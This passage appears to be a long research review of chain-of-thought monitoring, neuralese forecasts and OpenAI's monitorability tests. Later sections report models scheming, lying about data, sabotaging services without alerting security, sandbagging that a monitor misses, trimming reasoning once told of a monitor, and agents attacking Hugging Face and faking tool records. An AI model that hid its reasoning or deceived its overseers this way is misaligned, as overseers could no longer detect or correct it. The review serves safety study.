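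The passage gives a date and a mechanism but no probability. The fictional company makes its breakthrough in private, so outsiders might not learn of a real breakthrough for months. In July 2025 the authors pushed back their median date for an AI that could do all the coding work of a top company engineer by a year and a half, although they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. If AIs that can do research arrive later, one reason to expect neuralese in March 2027 is weaker, but the argument from the growing share of reinforcement learning remains.

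The explanation of why developers had waited also applies much better to Coconut than to looping. Geiping and colleagues' model repeats its block for all the tokens of a training text at once. This takes more computation, but the model can still train on every word in parallel during pretraining, rather than one at a time. GPT-6 Astra's reported architecture is partly looped, though Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still calls the reports rumours.

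### The case that text would last

*13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether in late 2025, lists six reasons to expect the change and seven to doubt it. The most important reason for doubt is again that recurrence across tokens rules out parallel training. According to the post, two ways around this problem are truncated training, like Geiping and colleagues' eight loops, and converting a finished model, as Hao and colleagues did, but neither had yet worked at scale.

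Limited training time is another difficulty. Runs seldom last more than six months, because developers want to use the newest chips and methods. If each pass through the model takes four times as long, the developer can fit in only a quarter as many rounds of training. Putting more text into each round partly compensates, but beyond a certain size larger rounds add very little. Looped models have the same problem, because their loops also have to run one after another.

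James Chua, whom the post cites, argues that natural language is a "sweet spot" for models because pretraining gives them a great deal of written reasoning to learn from, and no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. A reply in *ajskateboarder's Shortform* explains that this matters because pretraining requires the exact output the developer wants, and reinforcement learning requires a model that is already reasonably good. Coconut's results are consistent with this. When the model was trained without written solutions that were gradually removed, it did slightly worse on maths than one that answered immediately.

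Tokens may also be useful because they discard information. When a model passes a vector through hundreds of steps, small errors can build up. Choosing a token rounds the result to one of a fixed set of options, which removes small errors along with other information. *13 arguments* suggests that if a recurrent model had to learn a similar bottleneck to perform well, it would gain less from doing without text.

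Developers also have commercial reasons to keep a model's reasoning in text they can read. It helps them find out why a model failed, design better training and detect misuse. A commenter on the post quotes nostalgebraist, who switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for one task because seeing its reasoning made it much easier to write good prompts. According to the post, developers' interest in safety is a weaker reason, because they probably wouldn't give up a large gain in ability for long. A commenter predicts that every company would adopt neuralese once one of them made it work. Another commenter replies that if this is what would happen by default, people should push against it, even if that means a real loss of ability.

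The post also includes evidence for the other side, that the balance between pretraining and later training was already shifting. Developers had until recently spent about 100 times as much computing power on pretraining as on later training, but xAI's announcement of Grok 4 in July 2025 seemed to imply that the two were now equal for that model. *AI 2027* had set this as the condition for neuralese to become worthwhile. It is one company's announcement, but it weakens the argument from parallel training more than anything else in the post.

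The post reaches no confident conclusion, though it leans slightly further towards text than the forecasting markets it cites. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, an online forecast, predicts more firmly that language models in 2027 will "still use text-based chain-of-thought, not neuralese". It also predicts that people will widely agree that language models are reaching a plateau, so someone who expects rapid progress has less reason to accept its prediction about text.

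### What the forecasting sites said

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, and Manifold is a market where users bet play money. Their earliest question on latent reasoning with a known result asked whether, by 15 May 2025, the public would know of a leading model that did much of its reasoning in something other than natural language. In March, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *AI model conducting reasoning via non natural language* (2025) gave this an 18% chance, and it didn't happen. On 6 April, Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?* was also at 18%.

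Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) opened in June 2025. On 11 August, the median forecast was 19 June 2027. The middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to September 2028, with a 10% chance of a release after 2029. By 15 November, the estimate had slipped by more than five months, to 1 December 2027. The number of forecasters had also risen from 13 to 49, so the estimate may have slipped because the newcomers were more sceptical.

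Two Manifold markets accompany Schulz's paper on safety cases. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* covers the three to five best models in use ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art"). The condition in *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* is much harder to meet.

| By the start of | At least one top model (31 October 2025) | At least one top model (14 December 2025) | All top models (15 December 2025) |
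|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| July 2026 | 22% | 22% | 17% |
| January 2027 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| July 2027 | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| January 2028 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| July 2028 | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| January 2029 | 66% | 66% | 62% |
| January 2030 | 83% | 87% | 69% |

In December, traders put a higher probability on all the top models using neuralese by July 2028 than on at least one of them doing so, which is inconsistent because the first outcome implies the second. Apparently only seven people had traded in one market and two in the other, so differences of a few points mean little and the figures are not a reliable guide to what the field thinks.

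Traders in somewhat busier markets also expected the change within a few years. In April 2026, Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* gave 39% by the start of 2027, 57% by 2028 and 65% by 2029. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese" instead of human language* asked whether a top model with millions of users would do so by the end of 2030. Its probability fell from 86% in November 2025 to 70% the following February.

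These questions cover different things, though nearly all use the word "neuralese" or "latent". The April 2026 market counts any model that repeats a block of layers, because its creator decided in November 2025 that looping was enough. The market for the end of 2030 depends on whether people can follow the model's thinking. If a top model looped a few times before each word of clear English, the first market would resolve yes and the second would probably stay open.

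The Aether post uses a stricter measure, based on a definition by Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the 2023 paraphrasing experiments. It counts a model as neuralese if it can do more than 10,000 major operations in sequence without going through text. Roger's own threshold is 100,000. The post counts five such operations per layer, which makes 470 for Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers. By the same rough count, Geiping and colleagues' model does 660 with 32 loops and would need about 500 loops to reach 10,000. But if it carried its state over from one token to the next, it would pass 10,000 within 16 tokens. A forecaster interested in monitoring should therefore ask whether the hidden state carries over between tokens, and none of the Manifold questions uses that as its test.

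In late 2025, Roger's market on whether early transformative AIs would mainly use text stood at 47%. These near-even odds seem a fair reflection of the arguments at the time.

### The joint warning of July 2025

In July 2025, Korbak and 40 co-authors published their position paper on CoT monitoring. Eleven of the 41 were from Google DeepMind, six from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and others were from Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and independent research groups. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed it. All of them signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't bind their employers.

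The signatories include Bowen Baker, Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and Kokotajlo. Several of them later disagreed about Astra. Kokotajlo had forecast hidden reasoning only three months before he signed. His forecast is consistent with the paper, which doesn't predict that CoTs will stay readable. The paper calls monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" and describes four ways developers could lose it, each of which can be read as a conditional forecast.

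| If developers... | Then... | How firmly the paper puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly expand reinforcement learning on results | The CoT drifts away from readable language | Training "might no longer" favour legibility |
| Train the CoT directly, for example to be short or inoffensive | It reflects the model's real reasoning less faithfully | "Might" |
| Train outputs to look good, or let raters see the CoT | The CoT comes under indirect pressure | "Could", with "some" pressure |
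| Adopt designs that reason in activations | Models may not need to put any thoughts into words | "Might", but the safety advantage "would" then be lost |

The evidence for drift came from earlier work in which models fine-tuned on outcomes moved away from readable English. The paper cites Coconut and a looped model by Geiping and colleagues as examples of new designs. It also suggests that a hybrid design might keep part of the reasoning visible, and calls for research on when that would work.

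Developers can put indirect pressure on a CoT even when no reward depends on it. Suppose a developer reads a CoT, finds that the model is exploiting a faulty test, repairs the test and trains again. Over many training runs, this removes the faults that models mention and leaves the ones they don't. The paper compares this to evolutionary pressure. The pressure is probably much weaker than a direct penalty, but a developer can't avoid it entirely without ignoring what monitoring reveals.

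None of the four forecasts has a date, a size or a probability, so the one about drift is about as hard to refute as Karpathy's remark about English. Direct training on the CoT is the easiest condition to test by experiment, and Baker and colleagues had already done so that March. A change of design is the easiest to date, provided the developer discloses it. The missing details limit the paper as a set of forecasts, but it was mainly meant to influence decisions that companies had yet to make.

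They asked developers to build good tests of monitorability, to publish the results and the tests' limitations in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and to consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. A developer considering a design without a monitorable CoT might weigh whether to proceed, and explain its decision in the system card if it released the model.

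The paper sets no minimum score for monitorability and accepts that a developer could reasonably give up a little of it for a large improvement in alignment. It does not favor a firm promise to preserve the CoT as it was, because it considers it plausible, "though far from clear", that training models on their reasoning would turn out to be worth it. It also takes no position on whether companies should show users the raw CoT. Users could report problems they noticed, but a company that displayed its models' reasoning would have a strong incentive to train that reasoning to look safe.

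## January 2025 to spring 2026: mostly readable reasoning, with some strange language

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that much more reinforcement learning might cause a model's reasoning to drift away from readable language. A mild form of this had already happened in a prominent model. Researchers later found stranger language in some models and plain English in others, and OpenAI began to measure how much a monitor could learn from each kind of reasoning.

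### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning models R1-Zero and R1 in January 2025. Developers usually train a model on written examples of reasoning before they start reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company skipped this step for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would discover. It told a pretrained model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It then rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags, regardless of the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought (CoTs) grew much longer.

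Karpathy had remarked a few months earlier that properly trained models would stop thinking in English, and R1-Zero partly did. Its chains of thought were hard to read, and some mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the underlying model's training on text in several languages, especially those two. Unlike a private code, such text can be followed by a bilingual person or a language model acting as a monitor, so the mixing was probably a bigger nuisance to users than to overseers.

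R1-Zero's training also shows that the usual penalty for straying from an earlier version of the model (the KL divergence penalty) may do little to stop a model's language from changing. DeepSeek gave this penalty a weight of 0.001. If a correct answer earns one point, a model that always used an invented word to which the earlier version gave a probability of 0.001 would lose less than a hundredth of a point for it. DeepSeek also replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps, so the penalty discouraged sudden changes but did not limit how far the model could gradually change over the whole run.

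For R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the CoT.

Suppose the question is in English and 300 of the 2,000 words in the CoT are Chinese. The language reward is then 0.85 instead of 1. With one point for a correct answer, the Chinese words increase the expected total reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points.

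DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages steadily more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths performance was about the same, and coding performance was slightly worse. People who expected drift can cite the first result, and people who thought developers could prevent it with little loss of performance can cite the second. But DeepSeek tested only one small model, and the reward counts words regardless of their meaning, so a CoT that used English words in senses no English speaker would recognise would get full marks.

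The reward also puts direct optimisation pressure on the CoT, which OpenAI advised against two months later, although the pressure applies to the choice of language and not to what the model discloses. DeepSeek went further in R1's last stage of training. It applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but applied the safety reward to the whole response, including the CoT. We therefore can't use R1 to learn how readable or candid a model's reasoning stays when that reasoning isn't trained directly.

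### Does mixing languages help?

If strange language makes a model better at its task, developers lose performance by removing it, and that loss could grow. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mix English and Chinese more on harder questions, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the main trigger. It also reports that a model did significantly worse on MATH500, a set of maths problems, when prevented from switching languages.

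This doesn't quite prove that Chinese was useful, because forbidding the word a model was about to write can disrupt its reasoning even if that word had no advantage. The researchers also trained a small program to predict whether each possible switch would help. On all their datasets, guiding the model with these predictions gave better results than using one language alone. This is better evidence that some switches are useful, but it hardly supports the paper's description of mixing as "a deliberate strategy".

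Xie and colleagues had found the opposite on logic problems in 2025, where responses in a single language were more accurate. But if models switch languages more often on hard questions, mixed responses will contain more errors even if switching does no harm. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, so the effort to make its reasoning readable did not prevent it from doing well. The comparison can't show more than that because the two models differed in too many other ways.

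### The vocabulary of o3

A stranger case came to light in September 2025, when OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* announced a study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The study's paper, by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, included excerpts from the raw CoTs of OpenAI's o3. In one, where the model was deciding to lie about scientific data, the CoT included the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

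The Decoder described the vocabulary as internally consistent but opaque, with "marinade" and "overshadow" among the other frequent words. Readers worked out some meanings. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, an essay named partly after an online nickname for this language, "watchers" apparently meant human overseers, "fudge" meant sabotage and "cunning" meant getting round a constraint. Other words seemed to change meaning with context, and no one could interpret some combinations. DeepSeek's language reward would not have penalised these words, because they were ordinary English.

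o3's reasoning could also be easy to read. In another test, o3 had a goal of minimising environmental impact, while the user wanted to minimise costs. It wrote in its CoT that it had manipulated the inputs and that this was deceptive. A monitor would easily understand that passage, so an average legibility score for o3 would hide the difference between clear passages like this one and those that use terms that need explaining.

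*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, from late 2025, looked for the problem in a wider range of models. A language model graded how readable each CoT was. The Claude models' reasoning stayed readable, but most of the other models sometimes wrote text that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave a clear answer. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

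The study's evidence is mixed on whether the strange text helped the models reason. Accuracy fell sharply when a model had to answer from only the readable parts of its CoT, which suggests that the rest mattered. However, deleting passages from any argument can make it hard to continue, even if the passages were badly written. And when a model attempted the same question many times, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. If the odd words were a more powerful way of thinking, one would expect those attempts to be right more often. The odd words may be partly a by-product of training, mixed in with steps the model needed.

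In early 2026, the *Thinkish* essay described o3's CoTs as the least readable of those it compared, and nearly unreadable in places. It describes OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more legible, DeepSeek's models as sometimes switching into Chinese mid-proof, and Anthropic's and Google's models as reasoning largely in plain English. These are one writer's impressions and not scores on a common scale, but they count against the idea that CoTs only drift further from readable English over time.

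The essay infers that OpenAI corrected the language on purpose. If it did, the newer models weren't trained on results alone, so forecasts of drift under that kind of training don't apply to them. If the language instead improved because of better starting models or different data, those forecasts did badly. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so the newer models are weak evidence about the effects of training on results alone. R1-Zero and DeepSeek's small test model are better evidence, and the language drifted in both.

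### Measuring what a monitor can find

A monitor may still detect problems in oddly worded reasoning, while reasoning in perfect English may reveal nothing useful. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which tests monitors directly, using 13 evaluations of three kinds across 24 environments.

**Intervention tests** use the planted-hint design. Researchers run a model with and without a change to the task, and the monitor has to find evidence in the CoT of why the model's behaviour changed.

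**Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

In **outcome-property tests**, the monitor has to use the model's reasoning or actions to predict something about the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

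Some of the tasks involve misbehaviour such as cheating, flattery or bias about race or gender, and others involve ordinary reasoning. The ordinary tasks are there partly because a well-behaved model gives a monitor hardly any misbehaviour to catch.

The score, which OpenAI calls g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases the monitor flags among those that have the property, and the true negative rate is the share it doesn't flag among those that lack it. Suppose 100 runs involve cheating and 100 don't. A monitor that catches 90 of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 20 honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By the same formula, METR's monitor for clues on hard maths problems would score 0.993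 × 0.962, or about 0.96, though its task may have been easier.

The score weights the two rates equally, so it doesn't depend on how common cheating is. That makes it suitable for comparing models, but a developer can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect when cheating is rare.

According to the *Thinkish* essay, the tested models' scores at their highest reasoning effort ranged from about 0.65 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 0.82 for OpenAI's o3-mini. A monitor whose two rates were equal would need about 81% on each to score 0.65 and about 91% to score 0.82. The lowest score went to a model from a family known for its plain English, which fits the hint experiments, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote clear explanations that usually failed to mention the hint. Legibility scores would have been misleading about how easy these models were to monitor.

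The weakest results came from Scruples, a test of flattery, where OpenAI found very low monitorability. A model can flatter without working anything out, so its CoT can easily leave out signs of the flattery.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In almost every setting, a monitor that read the CoT did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The CoT monitor also improved faster when OpenAI let it think for longer. This is encouraging for using weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, because a weaker model can make up for some of its disadvantage by thinking longer about the text.

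Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI therefore tried to get more text from models after they had answered by asking follow-up questions, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". This made monitoring easier, most of all when the model had first reasoned only briefly. The model's CoT about the follow-up question was more informative than its reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and such a question would presumably alert a model that was trying to conceal something.

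To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. A larger model does more calculation for each token it writes, which gives it more opportunity to reason in its activations. Larger models are also more capable, so to separate the two effects, OpenAI ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared runs that solved about the same share of problems.

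At equal capability, a small model that thought for a long time was generally easier to monitor than a large one that thought briefly. A developer could therefore improve monitorability by using the smaller model and paying for more tokens, or by accepting slightly worse results. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax, the term Baker and colleagues had used for what developers give up by leaving the CoT unpenalised. Longer answers also keep users waiting, which OpenAI did not include in the cost.

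OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the pattern. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks. A small model that keeps up on maths and coding might fall further behind on unfamiliar work, which would make the tax larger.

The result agrees with the argument about no-CoT capability that larger models need to write down less. It also makes a forecast about "the best models" ambiguous, because their monitorability in 2028 will depend on whether developers have improved them mainly by making them larger or by letting them think for longer.

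### What reinforcement learning did to the scores

In OpenAI's training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1, average monitorability rose in the early steps, then levelled off. These are only two runs, and OpenAI said that much larger ones might still reduce monitorability.

One apparent decline on a single test turned out to be an error of measurement. Near the end of one run, scores fell on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the fall to noise. In an intervention test, the model attempts each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If p₁ is the share of attempts with the change that show the target behaviour, and p₀ the share without it, the estimated effect is

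p₁ − p₀.

The original method kept every question where the estimated effect was above zero. If the change has no real effect, but the model happens to answer wrong 12 times with it and 9 times without it, the estimated effect is 0.1 and the question stays in. The monitor is then expected to find signs of sandbagging in CoTs where there was none, and is marked down when it doesn't. About half of all questions with no real effect will pass this filter by chance.

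The standard error of that difference is about 0.12, so an estimate of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. The new method keeps a question only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. It makes this decision using 60% of the attempts and calculates the score from the remaining 40%. Using the same attempts for both would overstate the effects of questions that passed by luck.

With the new filter, too few questions remained after about step 600 to report a score. So the apparent fall was not evidence of hidden sandbagging, but the correction doesn't show that monitorability held up either, because the model had mostly stopped doing what the test was designed to detect. OpenAI had listed this problem among the limits of its tests, and it will matter more as models learn to behave well in them.

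In the academic study *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) checked for the early rise in two smaller models with public weights, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 4 billion. They trained the models on different kinds of problem for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. The table gives the average change in g-mean² for the two models.

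| Training problems | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Maths, code, science and instructions | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Maths, code and science | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers took the best of several noisy measurements, but they clearly depended on which problems were used in training. Training the larger model on science alone made it substantially harder to monitor on coding questions and in a sandbagging test. Adding instruction-following problems helped, even when they came after the other training.

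Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability didn't reliably rise with capability, and sometimes one rose while the other fell. The models' responses became more uniform and their attention to the prompt increased, but the study found little sign that their answers had come to depend more on the reasoning. A model that attends more to the prompt is more likely to mention a hint in it, which would raise its monitorability score without making the CoT a better record of how the model reached its answer.

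The models were harder to monitor on harder questions. This seems to contradict the idea that difficult tasks force models to write out their reasoning, but that idea concerns misbehaviour that is itself difficult, which this experiment didn't test. Most of the tests used planted hints. A hint is easy to follow however hard the question is, and a model working at length on a hard question has plenty to write about besides the hint.

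### Can a model control what its reasoning looks like?

All these scores hold only if the model isn't shaping its CoT to mislead the monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of whether models could do that if they tried. Its test suite, CoT-Control, contains more than 13,000 tasks based on existing question sets on science, general knowledge, software engineering and tool use. Each task combines a problem with one instruction about the CoT. For example, the model might have to solve a chemistry problem without using certain relevant words in its CoT, or end every sentence of the CoT with a given word.

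The controllability score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction. Across 13 reasoning models, OpenAI reported scores as low as 0.1%, and no leading model scored above 15.4%. The models understood the instructions, and often noted in the CoT that they were breaking the rule but kept breaking it.

In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the advantage levelled off. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control. However, OpenAI's figure for reinforcement learning, a more than tenfold drop, came from a single open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 training on maths problems.

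The OLMo result may have an innocent explanation, which is that training only on maths makes a model worse at following all instructions, whether they concern its CoT or its answer. A developer's full training includes much practice at following instructions. Xiong and colleagues found that such practice makes a CoT more informative, but it could also give a model more control over its CoT. In that case, the same training would help both a monitor and a model trying to evade that monitor.

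Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would bring out more control. Some worked on the instructions used in the search but helped little with new ones, such as writing without spaces between words. The search gives better evidence than a single prompt would have, but little evidence about what training could achieve. Emmons and colleagues had already found that enough reinforcement learning against a monitor could produce complete evasion.

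OpenAI called the low scores "a feature, not a bug". It reasoned that a model that can't keep a word out of its CoT when asked probably can't keep a plan out either. This is plausible for plans that take a lot of working out, but weaker for motives the model doesn't need to write down, since leaving those out takes no skill. Yan and Hewitt's models hid what they were rewarded for even though no one had asked them to control their CoT.

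OpenAI acknowledged several limits. The test used a model's ability to follow harmless instructions as a proxy for whether a model with bad goals of its own could hide them. The instructions covered a narrow range, so the scores might overstate or understate control in general. OpenAI didn't know why control was low or whether it would stay low. It proposed using the test as an early warning and reporting the scores for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

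### Opinion in spring 2026

That spring, OpenAI considered its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It was already using CoT monitoring to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, including by agents working inside the company. In April, Guan and colleagues released most of the test suite so that other developers could report comparable scores, and OpenAI added results for older models to those models' system cards. For the first time, forecasters had both a published measure of monitorability and a short series of past values to start from.

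The *Thinkish* essay was more guarded. Its author found the scores somewhat reassuring but expected the readable period to end eventually, because models would need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks.

Bronson Schoen disagreed more sharply with OpenAI's conclusion about reinforcement learning. In comments on the essay, he wrote that he had objected to that conclusion while reviewing the paper. He thought monitorability for misalignment had "very clearly degraded", and that OpenAI's tests missed this because they concentrated on highly incriminating behaviour. He accepted that monitors might still catch cases such as a model writing "Let's hack" when it plans to skip a test.

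Sabotage of research can look much more ordinary. An agent that wanted to sabotage a program it was training to detect dangerous requests could choose a poor training setting and write only that the setting seems reasonable. Honest agents often write the same thing, so a monitor would need to know why the agent chose the setting, and odd words like o3's make that harder to establish. Schoen said that finding clear evidence of misaligned intent in the scheming study had probably taken hundreds of hours of researchers' time.

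His evidence came largely from examples. OpenAI had a systematic set of scores, but they don't resolve his objection because they mostly measure an easier task. He wanted someone to build a test using sabotage that leaves fewer obvious traces, and doubted that CoT monitoring was yet good enough to pass it.

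## September 2026: OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought (CoTs) to work out what many agents had done and why. Peter Wildeford, policy director of the AI Policy Network, thinks reading the CoTs was one of the only ways to piece the events together (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

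Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said it was "heavily reliant on chain-of-thought". The agents were prone to tampering with their transcripts and had faked some records of their tool use. Greenblatt thinks that if they had been able to plan this in their activations, they could have built an elaborate false story with nothing in the reasoning to contradict it. Another researcher, Alex Mallen, wasn't sure the outside investigators could have made half of their findings without the chains of thought.

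Noticing an attack while it is happening is harder than investigating one that is already known. OpenAI was also relying on CoTs for this harder job. It had begun to monitor all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use inside the company, including the model's reasoning, and was extending similar monitoring to customers. But when OpenAI released the model on 3 September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

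### Shorter reasoning in ordinary tests

OpenAI first tested Astra without giving it any reason to hide. It used the test suite from Guan and colleagues, with a few additions, and scored monitors by g-mean² (the share of real cases a monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases it doesn't flag). OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as the monitor and varied what it could see.

| Monitor | What it sees besides the task | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
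|---|---|---|
| CoT only | The reasoning | Lower at most CoT lengths, with a smaller gap when CoTs are long |
| Actions only | Tool calls, their results and the final answer | Higher |
| Full context | Reasoning and actions | Lower at most output lengths |

Monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions. That presumably explains why the full-context score fell even though the actions had become more revealing.

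Most of the fall in the CoT-only score came from Astra writing less. Its CoTs were shorter, more were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length, the gap largely closed among the longer ones in three tests but remained in two others. One of those two covered destructive actions, which are close to what monitors are meant to catch. In the other, on health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the CoT justified them with a reason that seemed unrelated to the change. Turpin and colleagues had found the same fault in chat models in 2023.

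Comparing CoTs of similar length can make the decline look smaller than it is in practice. Astra writes long CoTs mostly at high reasoning effort, so the comparison often pairs Astra at a higher effort setting with Sol at a lower one. With both models at medium effort, Astra's CoTs were much shorter and its scores were lower on almost every test. A developer could recover some monitorability by paying for more reasoning, an extra cost that OpenAI described in 2025 as the monitorability tax, but users who choose a cheaper setting would not get that benefit.

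The wording also changed slightly. In a coding test that a model can pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but not clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

Little of the improvement in the actions-only score reflects greater openness. Astra was more open on the health questions and one science test, where its final answers mentioned the planted influence more often. But in a test where both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. In two more tests, the difference came mainly from the monitor misjudging Sol. A successor that is better at hiding data could lose much of this improvement without being any less honest.

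### Tests in which Astra tried to evade the monitor

OpenAI also told models to do something forbidden and keep a monitor from noticing, then removed those instructions from the record before the monitor read it. These tests measure what Astra can do when asked, and provide much weaker evidence of what it is inclined to do. In the table, recall is the share of real cases that the monitor caught.

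| What the model had to do | Monitor that read only the CoT | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's services | Astra evaded it far more often than Sol | Evasion close to zero for a monitor built for the test |
| Escape a restricted environment | Astra evaded it, especially at low effort | No successful evasion |
| Attack a decoy system | 100% recall, but less once Astra knew of the monitor | 100% recall |
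| Fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose | Under 11% recall when told to evade | Close to zero for OpenAI's first-layer monitor |
| Fail coding tasks on purpose | Zero recall when told to evade | 2.1% for OpenAI's first-layer monitor when told to evade |
| Solve a maths problem in secret | Not reported separately | 100% recall |

The first three tasks require actions that look bad to anyone who sees them, so a monitor with access to the actions hardly needs the reasoning. In the sabotage test, however, Astra sometimes completed the sabotage without paging OpenAI's security team, because the production system sorts alarms by priority and only the highest priority pages the team. In one run, Astra got a model running without monitoring, and even the monitor built for the test, which had access to everything, didn't rate this as suspicious enough to flag.

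Deliberate failure, or sandbagging, leaves no such trace, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model was mistaken or pretending. The monitor has to find the pretence in the CoT. When told to do badly on the questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both went from 84.8% correct to 68.9%. A monitor looking specifically for sandbagging caught nearly all of it in Sol, even when Sol had instructions to evade detection, but less than 11% of it in Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

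That conclusion depends partly on which monitor is used. OpenAI's first-layer production monitor had close to zero recall on these questions for Sol too, whether or not anyone had told the model to hide, so a developer with only that monitor would have missed Sol's sandbagging as well. With Astra, OpenAI lost the ability to catch sandbagging with the specialised CoT monitor.

Telling Astra about a monitor was sometimes enough to change its behaviour. In the decoy test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the decoy, because it rarely did so on its own. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, the CoT revealed every attack. OpenAI then told Astra that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions. Although OpenAI didn't ask it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and recall fell substantially. At the highest reasoning efforts, some successful attacks had no CoT.

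Zvi Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that Astra knows when it is doing something others would call wrong. A milder explanation is that a model ordered to attack something, then told exactly what a monitor can and can't see, might take that as a request for discretion. The sandbagging test gives this reading some support, because a sentence about monitoring made no difference there until OpenAI explicitly asked for evasion. Either way, Sol didn't react like this, and an agent in ordinary use could easily learn that someone reads its reasoning.

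OpenAI also tested whether a model could distort the monitorability measurements. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on the impossible coding tasks, the CoT monitor caught its cheating less often. Telling it to be more monitorable didn't improve the results. So Astra apparently couldn't raise its score by trying to be more monitorable during a test, but it could behave normally during the test and become harder to monitor afterwards.

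### No sign of a hidden code

The most encouraging result came from a test in which OpenAI gave models a software task and a maths problem to solve secretly on the side, with the answer to be hidden in the code they delivered. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output, so the model couldn't solve them in its activations alone. Astra solved them, but a monitor that looked for irrelevant maths always found the working. Sol failed almost completely on some problems it could normally solve. OpenAI inferred that Astra can't reason steganographically. In its shorter safety overview, it suggested that the risk of evasion may therefore be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning.

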